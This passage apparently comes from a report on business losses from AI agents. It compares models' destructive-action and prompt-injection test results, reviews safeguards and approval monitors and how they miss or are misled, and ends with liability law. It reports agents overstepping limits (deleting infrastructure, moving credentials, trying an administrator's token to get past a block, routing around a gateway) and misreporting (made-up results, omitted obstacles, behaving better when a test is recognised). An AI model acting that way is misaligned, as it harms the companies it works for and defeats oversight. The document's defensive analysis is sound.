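Many of the agents in the cases so far ran on models that their developers have since replaced. A company can reduce its losses mostly by waiting and upgrading if newer models no longer make the same mistakes, but if they still make them, or make new ones, it needs limits outside the model that work with any version. In most tests, newer models do less harm on a given task, although some releases have been worse than their predecessors. A company's total losses can still rise, because companies give better models more work and access to more valuable assets.

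### Old incidents with newer models

The fairest comparisons put different models in the same situation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* also tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications. It caused harm in 12% of the sessions with the hazard. The five main models caused harm in 15% to 35% of such sessions on the same 63 replications, and in 18% to 33% overall.

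Sonnet 5.5 also caused no harm in five replications that at least four of the earlier models had failed. In one of these, the iCloud case, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both deleted files in every run.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 12% figure runs from 9% to 18%, so Sonnet 5.5 may be no better than the best of the other five. The researchers also had to leave out 45 replications, 30 of them because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies. Those 30 may not be typical, because something in them set off the filter.

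In 23 of the replications, only older or weaker models failed. One of these recreated the transfer from Grok's wallet, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, made the same transfer. A company that picks a small model to save money may therefore still be exposed to mistakes that the leading models no longer make.

Among stronger models, the more capable one isn't always safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in 25% of sessions, compared with 18% for GPT-5.6-luna, the cheapest model in the same family. The gap was widest when a tool or package was malicious, with harm in 73% of sessions for sol and 49% for luna.

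### Destructive actions in Anthropic's tests

Developers publish their own test results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, covers several tests of destructive behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, lists the main results.

In one test of how often models act destructively on live systems, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2% and Mythos Preview 0.8%.

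Another test restarts a model partway through a recorded Claude Code session, with the first words of its reply already written, and checks what it does next. Mythos Preview, the newer model, acted destructively in 18% to 25% of these trials, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. It did better than Opus 4.6 in both tests, but its failure rate was more than 20 times as high in this test as in the previous one. A company can't use either rate to predict how often the model will delete something it shouldn't in ordinary work.

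Anthropic also ran automated audits that scored sessions for reckless tool use and for deception. Mythos Preview's scores clustered at 1 to 2 on both scales, while some of Opus 4.6's reached 8 or 9.

Greater capability doesn't fully explain these gains, because early versions of Mythos Preview behaved much worse than the final one. When someone asked an early version to end one evaluation, it ended all users' evaluations, despite a warning to be careful. All the most severe incidents happened before Anthropic applied its most effective training changes. The company hasn't seen such severe misbehaviour in the final version, though it still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

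Claude Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's June system card describes its behaviour as slightly less aligned, though better than that of most earlier Claude models. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions crossed a line.

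Anthropic found that the next version, Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic still rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November.

### Setbacks and progress at OpenAI

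OpenAI's models have also improved unevenly. NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI agents, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions users hadn't authorised more often than GPT-5.5 did, according to the GPT-5.6 system card published in June. It deleted infrastructure, made up results and moved credentials without permission. OpenAI attributed the change to greater persistence. Much of an agent's usefulness also comes from persistence, because a persistent agent finishes jobs that an earlier one would have abandoned.

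OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in one test. OpenAI built the test after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI concludes that users can delegate tasks with greater confidence in the newer model's judgement.

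That is strong evidence that a developer can fix a behaviour once it knows about it. It is weaker evidence about mistakes nobody has seen yet, because OpenAI designed the test around a known failure. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that in late September the company decided not to release its next Astra model, which hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks. Testing before release protected customers from that model, but the episode also shows that a fix in one version may not last into the next.

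OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents' work, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done. An agent that can't open three of forty invoices and doesn't mention it may cause a business more trouble than one that stops and reports the problem.

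GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores may therefore hide a decline in behaviour, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does at work. That suspicion is reasonable for any very low failure rate, but the card's results don't show how large the effect is.

### Resistance to planted instructions

The evidence of progress is more consistent for prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists it better than Sonnet 4.6 did, and that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

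A useful test lets the attacker keep trying and adapt to what fails. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's review of the Claude Fable 5 system card, reports such a test on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. Attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

Such figures are comparable only if they all count attempts or all count scenarios. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeed, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If at least one of 200 attempts succeeds in 0.41% of scenarios, the model is far more secure.

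A model's resistance also depends on how the attack reaches it. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting instructions that an attacker typed to it directly, but 97.13% for resisting instructions planted in outside content. The lower score is the relevant one for an agent that reads invoices or customers' emails. NeuralTrust found a similar gap in the card for GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored a perfect 1.000 when planted text arrived through connectors, the ready-made links to other services, but 0.910 when it arrived through function calls, which developers use to add their own tools. A company that builds its own tools may therefore get less protection than the best published score suggests.

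Part of the protection comes from the *harness*, the software around the model that runs its tools and enforces permissions. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in up to three harnesses. Each of its 128 cases gives the agent a harmless job and hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent handles, such as a setup guide or an email. The model GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's aim in 12.6% of runs in one harness and 54.7% in another. A company that upgrades its model and changes its harness at the same time could end up less secure.

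A model that resists attackers can also cause harm when there is no attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never caused harm in the Texas A&M sessions with planted instructions, but it caused harm in 26% of the sessions without an attacker.

### Fewer errors per task, but more tasks

A lower harm rate reduces losses only if the agent's work stays the same. If an agent does *N* tasks, each with a chance *p* of causing a loss, and the average loss is *v*, then

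expected loss = *N* × *p* × *v*

Suppose the online shop's agent handles 2,000 refunds a month, and one in 1,000 goes wrong at an average cost of $60. The shop upgrades to a model that makes half as many errors per task. The figures are invented, but they show how the effects combine:

| | Tasks a month | Harm rate | Expected incidents | Average loss | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
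| Old model, refunds | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | $60 | $120 |
| New model, same work | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | $60 | $60 |
| New model, three times the work | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 3 | $60 | $180 |
| New model, three times the work, now including payments to suppliers | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 3 | $600 | $1,800 |

If the harm rate halves while the number of tasks triples, the shop should expect 50% more incidents. Letting the agent pay suppliers has a larger effect in this example, because it multiplies the average loss per incident by ten. Together, these changes make the expected loss 15 times what it was with the old model. The shop may still be better off, since the agent now does much more work and human clerks also make mistakes.

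To keep its expected loss at $120 in the last case, the shop would need a model with one-thirtieth of the old harm rate. Anthropic's test on live systems shows an improvement of about that size, from 25.0% with Opus 4.5 to 0.8% with Mythos Preview. The replications show much smaller differences between models. Even the largest, between 35% for the worst of the five models and 12% for Sonnet 5.5, would not quite offset a tripling of tasks. The replications are probably the better guide to unfamiliar hazards, because the researchers based them on many different incidents and don't sell any of the models.

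Longer tasks give a model more chances to cause harm. If each step has a small chance *q* of causing harm, a task with *k* steps has a chance of roughly *k* × *q*. A model that halves the risk per step but takes on tasks ten times as long is therefore about five times as likely to cause harm in each task. But it may need fewer tasks to do the same work, so a company should compare models' harm over the same amount of work, not per task.

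Records of Codex use show that people are already delegating longer tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises software migrations that its engineers couldn't otherwise have completed. Such a migration can affect a company's whole codebase, and the engineers may not be able to check every change themselves.

### Does capability bring caution?

The argument for waiting for newer models is that many losses come from missing knowledge. A more capable model is more likely to recognize that an iCloud placeholder is empty or that a token amount is in the wrong unit, so it should avoid the mistake without explicit instructions. In 23 replications, only older or weaker models failed, which supports this argument.

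Agents sometimes recognise a danger and carry on anyway. In one harness, GLM-5.2 pointed out a specific security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in more than half. Mythos 5 also took some actions despite recognising that they were unacceptable.

Anthropic's experiments on Mythos Preview suggest that a model's caution depends partly on whether it deliberates before acting. The researchers strengthened patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotions or character traits. Strengthening the pattern for calm made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while strengthening those for frustration or perfectionism had the opposite effect. A knowledgeable model can still act without checking, so developers have to train for caution as well as knowledge.

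Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment, which is a reason not to rely on better models to prevent damage. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly, it may choose methods that people find harder to follow, and people have more reason to let it work unsupervised. Anthropic urged early users not to run the model unmonitored where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

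A company can check whether an upgrade helps by comparing the old and new models on its own work while keeping the agent's access the same. A few weeks without an incident are weak evidence. If an agent completes 300 similar tasks without causing harm, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 1%, which could still mean 60 incidents in the shop's 6,000 monthly tasks. Replications can add evidence about hazards the company hasn't met yet. Running the Texas A&M set on one model costs between $0.54 and $47, so developers and large customers could repeat it for every release.

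## Which safeguards work and what they cost

A newer model lowers the risk of harm but doesn't remove it, so companies also need safeguards outside the model. Some require a person or a second model to approve each action, while others are fixed rules in the surrounding software. Most also block some useful work, so a fair comparison has to count both the harm prevented and the tasks the agent can no longer finish.

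### Four kinds of safeguard on rebuilt incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* gives the broadest comparison. It reran about half of its rebuilt incidents with safeguards taken from the original reports or from the vendors' fixes. The table adds up the results for five models and shows how many tasks one of them, GPT-5.6-luna, completed.

| Safeguard | Sessions with harm, five models | Tasks GPT-5.6-luna finished |
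|---|---|---|
| None | 18% to 33%, depending on the model | 94 of 234 (40%) |
| Written rules, labels on outside text, or a model that monitors actions | 26 of 198 (13%) | No figure |
| Fixed checks on tool calls, such as allowlists and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 57 of 120 (48%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | 7 of 27 (26%) |

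Each row covers different incidents, so the table can't rank the safeguards precisely. GPT-5.6-luna probably finished more tasks with data tracking because those tasks were easier, not because the tracking helped. The zeros come from only 27 sessions per model, so the true harm rate for any one model could still be as high as about 12%.

The researchers also tested whether the safeguards still worked when an attack or hazard took a different form. Fixed checks, which often match the form of an action, such as a particular address or type of message, held up less well than data tracking. The simulated user had a perfect record, but the researchers did not try to deceive it, so we don't know how it would do against a clever attacker.

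### When a person approves each action

The simulated user approved only the actions that the task required. GPT-5.6-luna did badly with confirmation, and the researchers think it either waited at the confirmation or lost a step it needed when the user declined. The other four models finished a larger share of their tasks with confirmation than without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, finished 22 of 27 with confirmation and 134 of 234 without any safeguard. Requiring confirmation doesn't have to greatly reduce the work an agent completes, but the effect depends on how well the agent handles having to wait or being refused.

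A real approver is likely to catch less than the simulated one, which knew exactly what each task required and never got tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless, but they do mean that an approver sees very few requests worth refusing. If two of the online shop's 2,000 monthly refunds are wrong, a manager who reviews every refund has to spot those two among 1,998 good ones.

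Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous permission requests. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

The testers had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the files, because the projects were not their own, so an owner protecting a live database might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace human approval with an automatic check. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, because they stayed the same throughout.

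People look more carefully at plans than at individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans for whole jobs, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. A company that wants human approval to work could therefore ask for it rarely, on decisions large enough for someone to think about.

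### When a second model approves

Anthropic calls its automatic check *auto mode*. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action. The software lets low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without review.
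2. For anything else, a separate model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is no, the model considers the same action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands control to a person.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the decision, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions.

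In its developers' own tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The 17% matters most to a company worried about the agent's judgement, but with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

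The same check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their review to the check would have helped very little.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can use, and the reviewing model checks only requests to go outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue.

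In OpenAI's tests on largely artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security, since testers managed to mislead it. It also doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox, so it can't protect valuable files a company has put there.

### Why independent results look worse

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher error rates. The researchers gave three coding agents jobs such as cancelling tasks and clearing out old files. Claude Code's automatic check approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's 93%.

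The requests came from an existing benchmark that deliberately leaves unclear what the agent is allowed to do. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments without saying that it should delete only the user's own. The agent chose a colleague's files, and the check approved the deletion. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or anything else the agent had read. No check could have applied those rules reliably, whereas a person who approves an action at least knows what they meant to ask for.

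Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and project the job covered. The checks now approved 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked less of the legitimate work. Claude Code's rate of false blocks on these jobs fell from 42% to 2%. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't consistently help.

The sentence had an even larger effect on the agents. When all 128 jobs were repeated with it, none of the three agents proposed an action outside the permitted scope. The share of jobs that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Few other safeguards both reduce harm and increase useful work. The online shop, for example, could tell its agent to refund only the customer who wrote in, only for orders from the past 30 days, and never more than the price paid.

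These results show the most that clear instructions could achieve, because the researchers took each sentence from the answer key, whereas a busy manager will leave something out. Codex's check also approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because they seemed small or reversible. A stated limit therefore still needs a rule that makes the check enforce it.

### Running a command before deciding

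An approver may not be able to tell what a command will do from its text alone. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to delete temporary files with the standard command `make clean`. This command runs whatever instructions the project's own settings contain, and in some projects those instructions could delete the source code instead.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to keep its effects. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command in that environment without internet access and records what changed. A model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

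Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER contains 682 tasks with various dangers. In YoloFS-Ext, the harm is hidden inside a tool the user asks the agent to run.

| Approval system | Harm in SABER | Safely finished in SABER | Harm in YoloFS-Ext | Safely finished in YoloFS-Ext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
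| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% |

In SABER, Caper cut harm by about two-thirds, but the agent safely finished fewer jobs than it did with no approval. In YoloFS-Ext, the agent finished far more, because blocking the harmful tool gave it a chance to do the job another way. When the harmful tools were replaced with harmless ones, Caper wrongly blocked only 1% of the tasks.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode, because its checker was an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own. Auto mode also ran in different software from the basic version of Caper. With Caper running inside Claude Code, harm in SABER was 10.0%, still lower than auto mode's 14.8%.

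Caper adds about three seconds per approval and very little to the cost per task. Its main limitation is that it can reverse only what happens inside the saved environment, so it can't undo a bank transfer or an email. In a test of another system, which showed the agent its changes afterwards and let it undo them, SABER's harm rate was 21.2%, partly because nobody can take back a sent password.

### How CaMeL tracks data

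Data-flow tracking suits those cases because it checks information before the agent sends it or uses it to pay someone. The best-known design, CaMeL (2025), builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two models so that the one choosing the actions never reads text from outsiders.

Suppose the online shop's manager asks an agent to pay the invoice that a box supplier emailed this morning and to send the supplier a confirmation. An attacker has altered the email. It now gives the attacker's account number, and a hidden line asks the agent to forward the customer list. With the parts that *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, and a simple set of rules for the shop, the job goes like this:

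1. A planning model reads the manager's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, makes the payment and emails the supplier.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a label that records where the text came from and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount and the account number. It has no tools and can't change the program, so the request for the customer list achieves nothing.
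4. The interpreter stores both values with their labels. It still has a record that the account number came from an outside email.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the shop's policy, which allows payments only to account numbers from the shop's own list of suppliers. This number came from the email, so the interpreter refuses the payment.
6. The manager tells the agent to use the number on the list, and the payment goes through. Before the confirmation leaves, the policy checks that the supplier may read everything in it.

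Splitting the models would have protected the customer list but not the payment. In an example Willison quotes, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and some meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. Anyone who can edit the notes can change the address without giving the model an instruction. With the labels, the policy can reject an address from an untrusted source.

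*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks for agents, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports some loss of usefulness but predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The loss is probably greatest in jobs where the agent can't plan until it has read outside text, such as handling customer complaints.

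Someone also has to write the policy. It will block the first payment to every new supplier if it's too strict, and accept whatever amount the email states if it's too loose, since amounts normally come from invoices. The shop would still need to compare the amount with its order. Data tracking also does little to prevent accidents such as the iCloud deletion, in which the agent used only the owner's files and sent no information to the wrong place.

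### Allowlists, spending caps and sandboxes

An *allowlist* limits an agent to approved websites, recipients or commands, and a *spending cap* limits how much it can spend. Both are cheap and predictable, and neither depends on the agent understanding the situation. They work only if the agent can't change or bypass them.

Kodathala's gateway, which runs on a separate computer from the agent, relies partly on such limits. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, it blocked all seven actions that an attacker had caused, but it also blocked one legitimate payment because the recipient was new. A method that only marked outside text as untrusted let two of the attacks succeed.

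The gateway itself took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, so it added almost no delay. But when Kodathala left an agent's built-in tools switched on, the agent used those for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. A company that adds such a control has to remove every other route to the same action. Otherwise, the control's log may show perfect compliance while the agent bypasses the control.

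*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules with a technical block on destructive requests. In one test, an agent tried to delete a calendar through a forbidden route. The block refused seven attempts, even though the agent tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The agent then reported what had happened. Such persistence was rare. The block refused requests in only 5 of 90 steps, and agents given neutral instructions and no block took a forbidden action in 4 of 60 runs. A company pays for a block like this to deal with the few bad runs, so a long period without refusals isn't a reason to remove it.

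Sandboxes take more effort. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure each new capability and that isolation breaks down when the agent needs the network or the rest of the computer. A business agent nearly always needs access to something outside the sandbox, such as the company's email or accounts. Codex handles this by having a model review the agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this model only replaces the person who would have answered the request and doesn't widen the sandbox for later actions.

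### Approval of tools that later change

Companies often approve a tool once and then let agents use it indefinitely. If the software records only the tool's name, the supplier can change the tool and the approval will still apply.

A *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a text, solves part of this problem. Changing even one character of the text produces a different hash. The company stores the hash of the tool's description when it approves the tool. Before each use, the software recalculates the hash and blocks the tool if it has changed.

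*Replication of Agentic Security Events* tested both methods on a rebuilt incident in which a tool changed after approval. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the tool's description. The hash check protects the company even if the agent would have trusted the new description.

The hash covers only the text it was calculated from. A supplier could change the program without changing its description, so a company that runs the tool itself should also check the program's code. Each legitimate update will also need a new approval, and staff at a company with dozens of tools could end up approving those requests without reading them too.

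### Warnings that name the consequence

Many agents caused harm because they didn't recognise an ordinary hazard, and giving them the right information at the right moment can help in those cases. The Texas A&M researchers picked rebuilt incidents that each model had repeated in at least two of three sessions, and tested which added notes changed the result.

| What the researchers added | Sessions with harm, range across five models |
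|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note of the same length after each tool result | 83% to 98% |
| The rule again, in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A note that states the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |

In the rebuilt version of the Replit deletion, the best note warned that running the tests would delete the live database. With notes of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. The neutral note had almost no effect, so the agents were responding to the warning's content and not just to the interruption.

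Repeating a rule helped much less. An agent can try to follow "don't change live data" and still run the tests if it doesn't recognise that they change live data. Naming a safe way to do the job also worked fairly well, with harm in 17% to 60% of sessions. When a safe way was available but not named, harm occurred in at least 67% of sessions.

A warning takes little effort to add and leaves the agent free to work, but someone has to know about the hazard first. The people who run a system are best placed to write the warning. For example, a hosting company's software could return a warning that a volume holds the live database before deleting it. Some models still caused harm in more than half of the sessions with the warning, so it is a poor substitute for a block when the result would be irreversible.

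### A safety gate that missed the owner's losses

A safeguard can score well on a published test and still fail to prevent the losses a company cares about. Zhang and Jiang tested a safety gate that combined fixed rules with a language model's judgement. It caught all 176 harmful requests in AgentHarm, a set of tests about general crimes such as fraud and hacking, with no false alarms. In AgentDojo, where planted instructions made agents harm their owners, it caught only 4 of 27 harmful tasks. It stopped 1 of the 10 tasks involving financial harm and none of the 3 involving leaked credentials.

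The fixed rules matched patterns from AgentHarm, such as shell commands and particular file paths. The agents in AgentDojo used ordinary business tools to send money and emails, which the rules didn't cover. A simple language model without special rules caught 62.7% of the harmful requests in AgentHarm and 59.3% in AgentDojo. The paper therefore attributes the misses to the rules, not to the difficulty of recognising harm to an owner.

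That simple model also flagged 16% of the harmless requests in AgentHarm, which would be annoying in practice. The gate, by comparison, let through 97.9% of the legitimate tasks in AgentDojo. The 27 attacks are too few to give a precise rate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 33%. Even 33% is far below 100%, so a buyer should ask whether the vendor's test used the same kinds of tools as the buyer's own agent.

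Zhang and Jiang expected the gate to work better if its input included the user's goal. They added the goal as plain text in a trial of 12 tasks, and the gate caught only one attack. They conclude that the gate has to compare the goal with the action directly. Data tracking and clearly stated limits are two ways to do this.

### How much authority to grant

Security specialists and developers draw different conclusions from this evidence. Some think a person should confirm every consequential action. The FBI's advice comes close to this for systems that read outside text, and the Texas A&M researchers suggest requiring approval for destructive commands and payments. Supporters of this position can point out that no agent caused harm in the tests with a simulated user, and that a person knows things about the company that nobody has written down.

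The developers of coding agents prefer automatic approval within limits. They argue that constant requests for approval make people careless or lead them to switch the checks off. Automatic approval also saves a lot of time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, and Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. These companies earn more when customers use their agents more, which is a reason for some caution about their figures. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

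A stricter position is that agents should have no access to irreversible actions. An agent could draft a payment or an email to a customer, but a person would have to send it. This protects the company even if the agent is reckless and its automatic checker is wrong. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the actions in its large sample were irreversible, so the restriction would leave most of an agent's work unaffected. But that small share includes much of what a business would like to delegate, such as paying suppliers and replying to customers. If a person has to send hundreds of drafts a day, this arrangement also has the same weakness as constant confirmation.

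The dispute over human confirmation is largely about whether people will pay attention. If an agent makes five large payments a week, a manager can check each one properly, and confirmation is worth the delay. If it issues 2,000 small refunds a month, the manager probably won't check each one properly, and a cap with an automatic check is likely to prevent more losses. There is little reason to let an agent take actions such as deleting the only copy of a database, because the need is rare and the possible loss is very large.

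Companies can also make more actions reversible, for instance by delaying deletions and holding bank transfers until the next morning. They can then let the agent keep more of its authority.

The table below matches these safeguards to the five kinds of asset. The advice on customers has the weakest support because the tests focused on commands, payments and data, and rarely measured whether an agent told a customer the truth.

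| Asset | Safeguards to use first | What they cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and systems | Run commands on a saved copy before keeping the changes; delay deletions; keep backups out of the agent's reach | Some setup and a few seconds per command | The command affects something outside the saved copy |
| Data | Track where data came from and who may read it; allow only approved recipients | Someone has to write the rules, and new recipients have to wait | The agent sends the wrong data to an approved recipient |
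| Credentials | Keep keys off the agent's computer and let a separate gateway use them; tie the approval of tools to a hash | More setup, and a new approval for every update | The agent misuses a key's legitimate powers, or a tool's code changes behind the same description |
| Money | Set a cap and a list of payees that the payment system enforces; have a person approve new payees and large sums; use signed mandates where available | Delays to first-time and large payments | The agent makes wrong payments to approved payees below the cap |
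| Customers | State exactly what the agent may promise or refund; have a person review unusual promises and refusals | Slower answers in difficult cases | The agent states a false policy in a routine reply that nobody reviews |

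## Who bears the loss

When safeguards fail, the company that deployed the agent usually bears the loss first, because its own data or money is gone or its customers seek compensation from it. Whether it can pass the cost on depends mainly on its contracts. The strongest new rules on harm from AI protect private individuals, so they offer little help to a business that loses a database or a payment.

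### The case for each payer

The argument for making the deployer bear the loss is that the deployer chose the agent, decided what it could reach and profits from its work. Often only the deployer knows that a database is live or that a payee is new. Banks favor this argument. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

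Others would make the developer pay, since only the developer can change how a model behaves, and one fix reaches every customer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament debated this in October. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and one compared AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But that act mostly imposes safety duties and fines, and doesn't specify who must compensate a victim. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025.

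The charger comparison also has a weakness, because a deployer decides which files an agent can delete, while a charger's owner has no similar control over how far a fire spreads. Several companies may also have built parts of the same agent. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member who wants new rules, how difficult it is to divide responsibility among those companies.

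Hosting companies and payment services could also bear the loss, because they carry out the agent's request and can delay or reverse it. An insurer can spread a rare loss over many customers and require backups before it sells a policy, but it can't stop the agent. To set a price, it needs to know how often agents fail, and it can't learn that from public incident records. One bad model update could also cause losses at thousands of insured companies in the same week.

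The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way to choose in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A related test compares the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the loss it would prevent. If an accident has probability *P* and would cost *L*, the precaution is worth taking when

*B* < *P* × *L*

In an invented example, each customer of a hosting company has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a mistaken deletion that would cost $100,000, so the expected loss is $100 a year. A separate backup costs each customer $200 a year, which is too much for this risk alone. The host could build an undo feature for its 10,000 customers for $50,000 a year, or $5 per customer, which makes it the cheapest avoider.

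The PocketOS case looks similar, since Railway announced a way to undo such deletions a week later. But the answer depends on the loss. If an agent pays the wrong approved supplier, the deployer is best placed to compare the payment with the order. If a model looks for other people's credentials whenever a system refuses a request, its developer can correct that behavior most cheaply.

### Air Canada's chatbot

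The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

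Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied within a week of booking the first, and was refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity", a phrase that press reports often attribute to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, for which the airline was responsible.

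The claim was for *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong, that it had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that the reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted all of this. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a total of $812.02.

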